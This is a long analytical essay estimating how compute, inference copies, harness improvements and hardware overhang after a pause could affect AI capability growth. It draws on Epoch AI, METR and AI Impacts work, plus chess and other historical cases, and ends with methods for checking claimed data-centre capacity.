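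METR expects limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and more spending on algorithms to make up part of the difference. It also thinks AI will likely automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, which would speed up progress. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) expects compute growth to slow around 2029, and guesses that AI progress would slow perhaps two to three years after that. Whitfill and colleagues' model does not include such a lag.

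### Does compute limit capability at all?

Small models now regularly beat older ones that used as much compute or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, with about the same training compute. DistilBERT, an early example of a small model trained to imitate a large one, kept 97% of the large model's performance with 3% of the compute. An estimate that treated the hardware of 2023 as a limit on capability would have been far too low.

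Future methods could be better still, especially if AI systems do the research. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's argument that automated researchers could speed up work on training data by trying different datasets and seeing which work. Such gains might not require larger training runs.

A model that learns from a larger one depends on compute that isn't counted in its own total. Imitation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it doesn't let developers go beyond the model they copy.

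Discovering new methods takes compute too. Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", as Epoch AI reports. Other methods may help only at large scale. Reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, so nobody could have learned its value without a bigger one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they get too far ahead of the available training compute. A sudden algorithmic advance from automated research would then bring little benefit until developers had more chips. The paper calls the evidence that progress has favoured large runs conclusive, which seems too strong if that evidence comes from experiments as small as those of Gundlach and colleagues.

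A giant run would also take computing power away from experiments, which reduces its benefit. The 1 GW run would use slightly more computing power than OpenAI had for all its research and development at the end of 2025. If that stopped algorithmic progress for 100 days, the company would miss an efficiency gain of 1.35 times if efficiency triples each year, or 1.6 times if it grows sixfold. The ninefold increase in compute would then provide only about six or seven times as much effective compute as continuing the experiments. The loss would probably be smaller, since researchers could keep working on ideas that need few chips and would learn something from the giant run itself.

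## Getting more from models that already exist

A developer can also get more out of its chips without a new training run. It can run more copies of a model it already has, let each copy reason for longer, or improve the software around the model.

### How many copies the chips can run

For each token a language model writes, the chips read its parameters from memory, along with a stored record of the text so far, known as the cache. One reading of the parameters can add a token to hundreds of texts at once, but every text needs its own cache. A "copy" of the model is really one of these texts in progress. The memory left over after loading the parameters limits the number of copies, and bandwidth, the speed at which chips read memory, limits how fast they write:

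copies = (memory − parameters − reserve) ÷ cache per copy

tokens per second per copy = bandwidth ÷ (parameters + copies × cache per copy)

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) uses this method to estimate how many AI researchers a leading developer could run in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. The estimate is for a hypothetical 2027 chip. Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack has about 80% of that chip's memory and bandwidth, so the calculation also works for existing hardware. The example below uses 230,000 Blackwell chips, half of what OpenAI probably had at the end of 2025, because inference took about half of its compute spending.

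| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory in one rack | 72 × 192 GB | 13.8 TB |
| Parameters | 2 trillion × 1 byte | 2 TB |
| Left for caches | 13.8 − 2 − 1.4 TB in reserve | 10.4 TB |
| Copies per rack | 10.4 TB ÷ 25 GB | about 420 |
| Speed of each copy | 72 × 8 TB/s ÷ 12.4 TB | 46 tokens a second |
| Racks | 230,000 ÷ 72 | about 3,200 |
| Copies in total | 420 × 3,200 | about 1.3 million |

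Only the memory and bandwidth are published specifications. The number of chips is an outside estimate, and the sizes of the model, the reserve and the cache are guesses. The speed is a maximum because real chips also spend time waiting for each other.

The cache matters most. Dean assumes a model with 250 layers, each 50,000 numbers wide, working on texts of 20,000 tokens. With two stored values per position and half a byte for each, the usual formula gives:

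2 × 250 × 50,000 × 20,000 × 0.5 bytes = 250 GB

Dean's chip has 11 TB free for caches, enough for 44 copies at 250 GB each, but he gives 440, which would require caches of 25 GB. Some model designs shrink the cache tenfold or more, but he doesn't mention assuming one. The table uses his implied 25 GB. With 250 GB, the total would fall tenfold, to about 130,000 copies. Agents that work through 200,000 tokens of text instead of 20,000 would also reduce the total tenfold.

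A developer can also run fewer copies of a model at a higher speed. On 1,000 of Dean's chips, a 10-trillion-parameter model could run as 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. If the model were instead spread over groups of ten chips, with each group processing only ten texts at a time, the same chips would run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but the chips would produce 93% less text in total.

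Dean's table shows the leading developer running 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second on 6% of its computing power at the end of 2027, though his summary gives about one million copies. The count depends on his forecast of how developers will divide their compute, which he calls a best guess. It also depends on the best model shrinking from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming far more capable, an assumption that comes from the scenario rather than from any hardware trend.

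Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a newer worldwide estimate, from October 2026, that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once with frontier models, or billions with efficient open models. The choice of model therefore affects the estimate more than any remaining uncertainty about the number of chips.

### From copies to workers

A copy of a model can write quickly without doing a person's work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* starts instead from the number of tokens OpenAI's models process in a day. In 2025 the company had an estimated 480,000 H100e for inference, enough for about 10²⁵ FLOP a day at realistic utilisation. GPT-5 probably takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so those chips could process roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate based on ChatGPT's message counts gives about 20 trillion, and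 Epoch AI's median estimate is 19 trillion.

The rack example gives only about 5 trillion tokens a day, despite using slightly more computing power. This is probably because its texts are long. If they were a quarter as long, four times as many copies would fit in memory and the total would rise to about 21 trillion.

Epoch AI converts tokens into workers in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives 80 million workers. The second uses METR's software tasks, where GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on work that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a working day. That gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two estimates, Epoch AI gets 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

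The second conversion is more convincing because it measures the tokens a finished task takes. It also shows why copy counts fall as models reason for longer. If a task takes ten times as many tokens, the same chips do the work of a tenth as many people.

Both conversions apply only to tasks the model can do. Epoch AI warns that its 7 million workers couldn't replace 7 million employees, because most jobs include tasks the model can't do however many tokens it uses. This was still true of much newer models in November 2026. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI tried six of them, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

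### Counting in brains

An older method divides the world's computing power by that of a human brain. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough. If 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025:

16 million × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = about 32 million brains

The more likely stock of 14 million H100e gives 28 million brains. Carlsmith also considered 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, which would give 3.2 billion and 320,000 brains respectively.

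Carlsmith estimated how much arithmetic would be enough to match a brain with the right software. Nobody has software that does everything a brain does, so the figure of 32 million brains doesn't measure what AI can do now. The calculation also uses the chips' peak speed, while Epoch AI assumes that inference reaches only 5% to 30% of it. At those rates, the estimate falls to between 1.6 and 9.5 million brains.

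Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 7 million workers, but the brain method gives only about 100,000 for the same chips. Epoch AI calls this a 500-fold difference, but by its own figures the difference is about 70-fold. GPT-5 needs roughly 1 to 5 trillion FLOP/s to produce tokens as fast as a person thinks, which is hundreds of times less than Carlsmith's figure for a brain. This gap doesn't show that GPT-5 is more efficient than a person or that Carlsmith was wrong, because a brain does far more than produce words.

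*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) counts AI systems in particular roles, such as virtual friends, assistants and robot workers, which avoids the brain comparison. A system counts as a digital mind, whether or not it is conscious, if it shows enough of five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence.

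Shiller makes one estimate from demand and another from the supply of chips. For 2030, the demand estimate has a median of 4.8 million digital minds and an upper limit of 2.3 billion. The supply estimate is 44 million if digital minds get 0.01% of the world's AI computing power. All of that computing power would support 440 billion, but only because he uses Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, as his benchmark. The model in the rack example has nearly 300 times as many parameters.

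Counting roles shows that the hardware for one continuous copy can fill many part-time roles, which copy counts miss. Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for about six hours a week, so that hardware could serve 28 of them. He concludes that demand, more than computing power, will probably limit the number of digital minds. That is plausible for companions built on small models, but it doesn't describe the market for frontier models in 2026, when Anthropic's customers wanted more than it could supply.

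### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Instead of serving more users, a developer can spend its tokens on harder problems. A model can reason for longer in one attempt, or make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 91% chance of solving it at least once in six attempts. More attempts waste computing power if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

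*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) provides unusually good data on both. Bloom, a mathematician, chose 68 important conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Five models each got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

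OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the test used those of an older model, which were about half as high. As a result, Astra's unsuccessful attempts ran until they had cost between $545 and $572, nearly double the intended budget. The extra spending raised the number of solutions from two to three, but Adamczewski and Bloom left the third, which cost $405, out of the score.

They then made many more attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures, and the total cost rose from roughly $20,000 to over $220,000. Counting failed attempts, the first two solutions cost about $10,000 each and the other three about $67,000 each.

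| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Repeated attempts helped with three of the 61 conjectures. Two others didn't need them, and none of the remaining 56 was solved in a combined 172 attempts. The average chance of success per attempt on those 56 is therefore probably below 2%, but there is too little data to distinguish 1% from zero.

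The difference would matter a lot to a developer with many chips. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, $220,000 buys about 130,000 H100e-hours, which OpenAI's inference chips at the end of 2025 (about 870,000 H100e) could have supplied in nine minutes. In a day, they could have made more than 500 attempts at each of the 56 conjectures. Those attempts would solve nearly all of the conjectures if each attempt had a 1% chance of success, but only about three if the chance were 0.01%.

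Evidence from an earlier model points towards the lower end. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* covers 32 runs of GPT-5 in 2025 on an older set of hard mathematics problems. It did not find many more problems that GPT-5 would solve if given 100 more attempts. Even after pooling the runs of many models, Epoch AI expected the share of problems solved to level off below 70%.

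Such limits apply to particular models and don't last. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. Epoch AI didn't run the attempts behind those proofs and gives no costs for them, so it's unclear how much of the progress came from a better model and how much from more inference.

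Mathematics also suits repeated attempts better than most work, because the checker picks out the one correct proof from hundreds of failures. A company that asked for 500 business plans would have to read them. But the checker needs proofs written in Lean, which can make them much longer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise, so some of Astra's failures may have been correct ideas that it couldn't formalise within the budget.

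Inference is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Better chips account for little of this drop, since computing power per dollar improves only about 1.35-fold a year. But much of the drop comes from newly trained models, so a developer that stopped training wouldn't get all of it.

### The software around the model

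Elicitation can raise a model's score without changing its parameters. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses, the software that connects the model to a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The Standard harness keeps only the model's written notes from one step to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and it condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

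| Reasoning effort | Standard: score and cost | Provider Adapter: score and cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,800 | 96.7%, $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,200 | 98.0%, $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,100 | 98.4%, $19,300 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,700 | 99.9%, $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,300 | 98.4%, $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,100 | 98.6%, $17,300 |

Changing the harness raised Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9% at a lower cost. Longer reasoning helped much less. With the Standard harness, going from medium to high effort added 16 points, and each later step added about 4. With the other harness, scores had almost no room to improve. Maximum effort was the cheapest setting with either harness, so more reasoning doesn't always take more compute in total.

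OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% while using a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support this finding.

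ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool Codex already use both settings, so these results don't mean that users had been getting only two thirds of what Astra can do. The low scores mostly came from a test that discarded the model's reasoning after every move. ARC Prize still uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models on equal terms, but the higher score is the relevant one for estimating what existing models and chips can achieve together.

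In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues proposed measuring improvements to existing models by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a developer would need to get the same improvement. They reviewed tools, prompting methods, supporting software, ways of choosing among answers, and further training on generated data. Most of these improved models as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as its original training.

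Ho and colleagues' formula converts a fivefold increase to about 6 ECI points and a twentyfold increase to about 11, so one good enhancement would match the 6 to 10 points expected from the 1 GW run. But each gain applied to particular benchmarks, and the gains from several enhancements that fix the same weakness don't multiply.

The models in that review came before the reasoning models of late 2024. Developers have since built many of the same techniques into training, and Epoch AI later estimated that reasoning methods reduce the pretraining compute needed by a factor of ten, a gain similar in size to those in the review. Current models already include much of this gain, so applying the 2023 factors to them would count that part twice.

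The unit also doesn't work in cases like ARC-AGI-3. A larger model would still lose its reasoning after every move under the old harness, so perhaps no amount of extra training would match the better software.

### Why copies don't simply add up

A million copies of an AI model can answer a million customers, but they are much less productive when they all work on one research problem, because repeating a discovery is worth almost nothing. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard economic models leave this out. In those models, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are.

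Some steps have to wait for others. If a share s of a project has to happen in sequence, n copies can speed it up by at most:

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

If 5% of a project must be done in sequence, a thousand copies of a model finish it 19.6 times as fast as one copy, and a million finish it 20 times as fast. A developer in that position would do better with fewer, faster copies, even if that meant losing most of the total output. But generating text faster doesn't shorten a training experiment that takes a week.

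Coordination also gets harder, because the copies have to divide the work without duplicating it and learn from one another's results. Trammell expects AI systems to be better at some of this than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records at once. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

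A further problem for AI research is that experiments need the same chips as the copies. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if the copies' ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, a laboratory should run no copies and use the chips for experiments. That goes too far, because copies can also write code and analyse results, which frees people to plan better experiments. Dean's forecast is more reasonable. It assigns 6% of the leading developer's computing power to research agents and 35% to their experiments at the end of 2027, on the grounds that more agents would only wait for chips.

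Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* puts more weight on the number of researchers. It argues that once AI can do all of AI research, developers could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers, and progress would become much faster. Trammell also expects automation to speed up research greatly, but disagrees about how long adding more copies keeps helping.

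Hardly anyone has measured how much more a group of AI agents achieves as it grows. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. The group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work would show how many of the copies that fit on the chips are worth running.

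## Whether unused hardware would bring a sudden gain

The formulas that relate compute to capability predict steady gains, but some researchers expect accumulated hardware to cause a jump. They argue that computing power builds up while some obstacle keeps developers from fully using it. When the obstacle disappears, developers can use several years' worth of hardware at once, and capability rises much faster than usual.

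In *Hardware overhang*, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, defines an overhang to include hardware already in use, as long as its owners could divert it to powerful AI systems once the software exists. Chips now used to select advertisements would count, although their owners would lose revenue by switching them.

### What holds the hardware back

In the oldest version of the argument, AI is held back by missing algorithms. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described this version in 2012, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Muehlhauser and Bostrom suppose that computing power keeps doubling while the software for human-like intelligence proves extremely hard to write. Cheap hardware would then be widespread by the time somebody writes the software, so AI systems could quickly outnumber people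 and might think thousands or millions of times as fast. If the software came before the cheap hardware, the first powerful AI would be expensive to run and would stay rare.

Existing chips would support only part of this scenario. In the GB200 rack example, each copy writes at most about 5.5 times as fast as a person thinks, and Dean's fastest arrangement, on better chips, reaches about 160 times. Epoch AI expects memory to support 33 to 171 million frontier agents, far fewer than the human population. That would still be an enormous workforce to gain in a few months, and billions of copies of efficient small models could run.

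Forethought's argument about automated AI research is a newer version, in which better software alone could plausibly make progress faster and faster, even without more chips.

A pause in AI development could also leave hardware unused, because developers would know how to use it but would not be allowed to, or would choose not to. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger describes the worry that rapid progress would follow such a pause. Suppose every government banned progress in AI capabilities for five years and then fully lifted the ban. If chips kept improving during the ban, developers could immediately train much larger models than before, and capability might quickly return to its old trend. Safety researchers would have had less time to study the most advanced models, and society less time to get used to them, than if progress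 had been steady.

The obstacle could also be money. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman points out that a sudden increase in funding, or a fall in the price of compute, would let a developer scale up quickly without an earlier pause. He leaves this case aside, but it's fairly easy to put an upper limit on the gain. If OpenAI and Anthropic took over every other AI chip in the world, they would have only about five times as much compute, which would add about 6 ECI points by Ho and colleagues' formula.

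Some writers also use "overhang" for the gap between the computing power needed to train a model and the amount needed to run it. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* guesses that GPT-4 took about 10,000 GPUs to train and needs about 8 to run. A reply on AI Impacts' blog points out that one training run can therefore take the world from having no model with a given capability to having a great many copies of one. This happens with every new model, whether or not hardware was previously held back.

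### Modern chess programs on old computers

Researchers can use chess to measure how far hardware can get ahead of algorithms. In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 480 special-purpose chess chips. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how small a computer could have done the same with modern software.

Hippke used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, which search through possible moves and score the resulting positions with hand-written rules. Stockfish played about 10,000 games against slowed-down versions of itself and against older programs. Hippke slowed these versions by limiting how many positions they could examine, then used old speed tests to work out which year's computers could have examined that many in a tournament game.

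At full speed, Stockfish had a rating of about 3,400 on the Elo scale, which measures the strength of chess players. Kasparov's was about 2,850. Stockfish fell to that level on hardware as slow as a 100 MHz 486 processor, an ordinary desktop chip from 1994. Hippke put the overhang at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

A year later he repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using Stockfish's measured speed on old processors instead of the processors' general speed ratings. This moved the date at which a home computer running Stockfish could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. Home computers running the software of their own day reached that level only around 2006, so the gap was still nearly ten years.

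The dates are less certain than the size of the gap suggests. Hippke's own table implies a date before 1997. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 examined 6,200 positions a second, or about 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds per move his baseline allowed. With that many positions per move, Stockfish scored about 2,980. Hippke warns that matching speeds to years before 2000 can be off by "a factor of a few", which could move a date by several years in either direction.

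Better algorithms also need a minimum amount of hardware. At the top of Hippke's range, where Stockfish examined 17.5 million positions per move, halving the number of positions lowered its rating by only 14 points. Near the bottom, going from 8,500 positions to 4,300 lowered it by 335 points.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) tests how much newer hardware helps older chess software. Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games against modern Stockfish, so Hippke could not measure its strength. He then compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish and found that the older one needed 32 times as much computing power to play as well as the newer one. Affordable processors had become only eight times as fast in that time, which was enough to close 30% to 50% of the gap in ratings. Better algorithms accounted for the rest, at least in the very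 fast games he tested.

Better methods brought a 32-fold gain in chess over eight years, or about 1.5-fold a year. Researchers estimate a threefold yearly gain for text prediction. This suggests that in language models, better methods could open a gap faster than they did in chess between what existing hardware does and what it could do.

But Stockfish 8 is unusual in needing no training. A computer from the 1990s only had to run the finished program, whereas a language model's abilities come from a training run that may be far beyond old hardware. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, loses more strength on slow computers. It reaches a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, which is about twice the computing power Stockfish needs for that rating. Some old machines have too little memory to run such programs at all. The same problem could arise with AI chips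 if future models need more memory or faster connections than older chips have.

The programmers of the 1990s would also have had trouble finding the better algorithms. Stockfish's developers test a change by having the program play thousands of quick games, which would have taken much longer on a 486. The hardware of 1994 could probably have run a champion-level program, but it may not have been fast enough to develop one.

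Chess programs improved gradually as programmers found better algorithms a few at a time and used up the overhang. The best program on Hippke's yearly list scored 1,631 in 1984, and by 2005 the best program had passed human champions. A sudden jump would require one discovery, or a few close together, to account for most of the improvement. The experiments show that hardware can be sufficient for a capability ten years before programs achieve it, but they don't show that the capability then arrives suddenly.

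### Technologies that stopped and started again

Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress to see whether pauses in other technologies had led to catch-up growth, and concluded that they had not. The graphs came from a database with 135 entries and from 21 case studies by AI Impacts. He was looking for a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the trend because an important input had improved during the pause.

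The closest case was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and nobody set another record until 1947. Jet engines improved greatly during and after the war, but private buyers had little access to them before 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose quickly for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend before another pause. Few people spent much money on record-breaking cars, so Heninger suspects somebody would have fitted a jet engine earlier if the record had mattered more.

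Optical cable capacity fits the expected pattern much better, because it paused and then returned fully to the trend. Heninger excludes it because the pause had a technical cause. Engineers needed three changes to work together before they could introduce the fourth generation of cables. The case is therefore a poor precedent for a ban, but a closer one for missing algorithms. But the fast growth came from the new design, and there is no sign that it depended on a stockpile of unused inputs.

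Heninger also considered Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industry in general improved during those years, so alcohol might have suddenly become cheaper after the ban. He couldn't find comparable prices, but people drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest a large fall in price.

Heninger gives several reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. When biologists ended their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, strict guidelines replaced it, and the rules are still tighter than before the moratorium. Investors and skilled people leave a field they expect to remain restricted. A ban can also slow progress in an input if the banned technology accounts for much of the demand for it. Racing cars hardly affect the market for jet engines, but AI is the whole market for Google's TPUs. Heninger concludes that AI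 progress would be more likely to resume at its old rate or a slower one than to catch up.

Readers raised good objections in the comments on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, and one proposed warships as an example of overhang. The Washington naval treaty limited construction between the wars while aircraft kept improving, and the United States then built ships very quickly. By the reader's count, the US Navy's tonnage rose 5.75 times between 1940 and 1945, and its aircraft carrier strength about 8.4 times.

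Heninger found something like an overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian, but not for the other great powers. A naval historian then persuaded him that the data were unreliable, in places by a factor of ten. Better data wouldn't make the case much stronger, because the United States built so many ships for the war, and a country that multiplies its spending will get more ships even if nothing held it back before. Another commenter doubts that the United States would have had 30 large carriers by 1945 without the war, with or without a treaty.

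A stronger objection is that AI, unlike most technologies, may depend mainly on compute. Most technologies advance only as fast as researchers can improve them, so a pause in research leaves them nothing to catch up with. But a commenter on AI Impacts' blog expects compute to keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier development pauses. If AI does depend mainly on compute, most of the graphs in the survey are poor comparisons. Compute seems to account for roughly half of recent AI progress or a little less, which would put AI somewhere between these cases.

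The hundreds of graphs are also weaker evidence than they seem. A graph can count against catch-up only if an outside event paused the technology while its inputs kept improving, and the pause then ended. Heninger describes only two such technologies in any detail, fast cars and legal alcohol. One partly caught up, and the other has no usable price data. He reports that many other technologies paused and then grew at a similar or slower rate, but he doesn't say how many of those pauses had outside causes. The survey gives good reason not to assume that catch-up is normal, but it can't be used to estimate how likely catch-up is for AI.

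### How much a pause would store up

In *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman first asks whether a developer that resumes large training runs after a pause would continue at its old rate or catch up with where it would have been without the pause. He thinks the answer is somewhere in between. He also asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if somebody had trained a model of that size in 2018. If methods improve threefold a year, the 2018 run would have achieved only as much as a 2023 run with about 240 times less compute. This figure is rough because some improvements help only large runs, but it illustrates how much a developer would lose if its methods did not improve during a pause.

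The 1 GW example, a 100-day run of 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, gives a starting point for estimating the effect of a one-year pause. Suppose a developer had just completed such a run when the pause began, and that its own chips grow at the same rate as the world's stock. Ho and colleagues' formula then gives the gain in ECI points from the first run afterwards:

gain = 22 × 0.168 × ln(growth in chips × gain in efficiency)

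| World stock during the pause | Largest 100-day run afterwards | Gain if methods stand still | Gain if methods improve threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 4 points | 8 points |
| Grows by half | 6.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.5 points | 6 points |
| Stays flat | 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | none | 4 points |

By the same formula, a year without a pause would add about 10 points to the ECI, from runs five times as large and methods three times as efficient. (The ECI has risen by about 15 points a year, so the formula misses part of the progress.) Developers would therefore recover most of the lost progress if chip deliveries and research both continued as usual. If either stopped, they would recover less than half.

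The 8-point gain would take more than 100 days to arrive, because post-training and testing follow the 100-day training run. Gaining 8 points in 100 days is about twice the normal pace. That would be a few months of fast progress rather than a leap to a new kind of system, unless some important ability appeared within that range.

Full catch-up after a pause is also unlikely for reasons the table leaves out. Stein-Perlman argues that a very large training run goes better if the developer has done one a tenth as large the year before. Without that step, the developer would have to solve the engineering problems of a much bigger run without having met them at a smaller scale. A pause would also interrupt the revenue, investment, staff and data that new models bring in, which help to build the next model.

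The existing gap between the largest training run the hardware could support and the runs developers actually do can't simply be added to the gain after a pause. OpenAI could in principle have trained GPT-5 with about eight times as much compute, but its reasons for a smaller run, such as a lack of time and data, would still apply when the pause ended. If the stock of chips tripled, a run about 24 times as large as GPT-5's would be possible, but developers wouldn't necessarily want to do it.

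Chip purchases probably wouldn't stop at once if a pause applied only to the largest training runs. Final training runs accounted for only about 7% of OpenAI's total spending on compute in 2024, and its other work could continue. The larger risk to chip makers is that investors would expect less from future models and stop paying for new data centres. If a pause also halted chip deliveries, any catch-up afterwards would come only from better methods, as in the table's last row.

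Applying the recent growth rate to a pause as long as Heninger's five-year ban would greatly overstate the hardware available at the end. Tripling every year for five years would turn 20 million H100e into nearly 5 billion, while Epoch AI's highest estimate for a single training run in 2030 is 400 million.

None of this matters if the limit is permanent, since developers could never use the extra compute. Stein-Perlman lists ways it could end suddenly: the law expires, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it because a rival country seems to be ahead. Developers might also evade it. The naval treaty had similar problems. Italy misreported the weight of its ships, Britain exploited a loophole, and Japan eventually withdrew.

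A high limit on training compute is much easier to enforce than a low one, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP occupies about 15,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilisation, while a single H100 can complete 10²⁰ FLOP in a day and a half. Stein-Perlman suggests a limit that rises gradually instead of one that ends on a fixed date. If the limit rose as fast as the stock of chips, no unused hardware would build up.

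### What the pauses of 2026 can tell us

OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 for safety reasons, but that pause was too limited to test the argument, which concerns a halt to all large training runs that lasts long enough for the stock of chips to grow noticeably. When one company pauses part of its training, its other work and its rivals' work continue, so it may lose some of its lead without unused hardware building up across the industry.

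Short pauses would also have effects too small to detect. If the stock triples in a year, it grows by about 10% in a month, which adds a third of an ECI point. A three-month halt in every large run would raise the ceiling by about a third, which adds one point. The best models normally gain almost four points in three months, and GPT-5 and Grok 4, released within weeks of each other, differed by about three points. A good or bad release after a pause of a few months would therefore be almost no evidence about the effect of stored-up hardware.

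A better test would compare the compute used in the last large training run before a pause with that used in the first one after it. It would also need to include how many chips the developer added between the two runs and how the developer used them in that time. Developers haven't published training compute for their 2026 models, so outsiders can't yet make that comparison.

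## Checking estimates against built sites, filings and past forecasts

Companies and journalists use "capacity" for anything from an announced plan to a hall full of working chips. A claimed gigawatt is of little use in an estimate until someone establishes how far along the site is and what the gigawatt includes.

### Testing a claimed capacity

A data centre goes through five stages, which leave different evidence.

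| Stage | Evidence | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Press releases, planning documents | The plan shrinks or moves elsewhere |
| Contracted | Signed deals, commitments in company accounts | The supplier hasn't started building |
| Built | Roofs and cooling equipment in satellite images | The halls are empty or lack electricity |
| Powered | Substations, connected turbines, company statements | Permits allow less power than the equipment can supply |
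| In use | Statements by owners and customers, metered electricity | Average use is well below the peak |

The next step is to convert the power into H100e, as Epoch AI did for OpenAI's fleet. If the claim covers the whole building, the power first has to be divided by the PUE at peak load to get IT power. Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 for the largest technology companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. With GB200s, a gigawatt of IT power supports about 1.21 million H100e, while a gigawatt of building power supports about 0.86 million at a PUE of 1.4.

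Chip counts can mislead too. Nvidia's GB200 is strictly a module with two GPUs, but "50,000 GB200 chips" usually means 50,000 GPUs. A site's power use can show which is meant. SpaceX reported that 110,000 GB200 processors at its Colossus 2 site used about 210 MW, or about 1,900 watts each. That is close to the 1,833 watts that one GPU and its share of the server need, and far too little for two GPUs.

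Satellite images show whether the equipment exists. AI data centres produce so much heat that most of them have cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, where analysts can count it. Rows of backup generators and an electrical substation help to distinguish them from warehouses. Epoch AI then calculates:

IT power = cooling units × capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead

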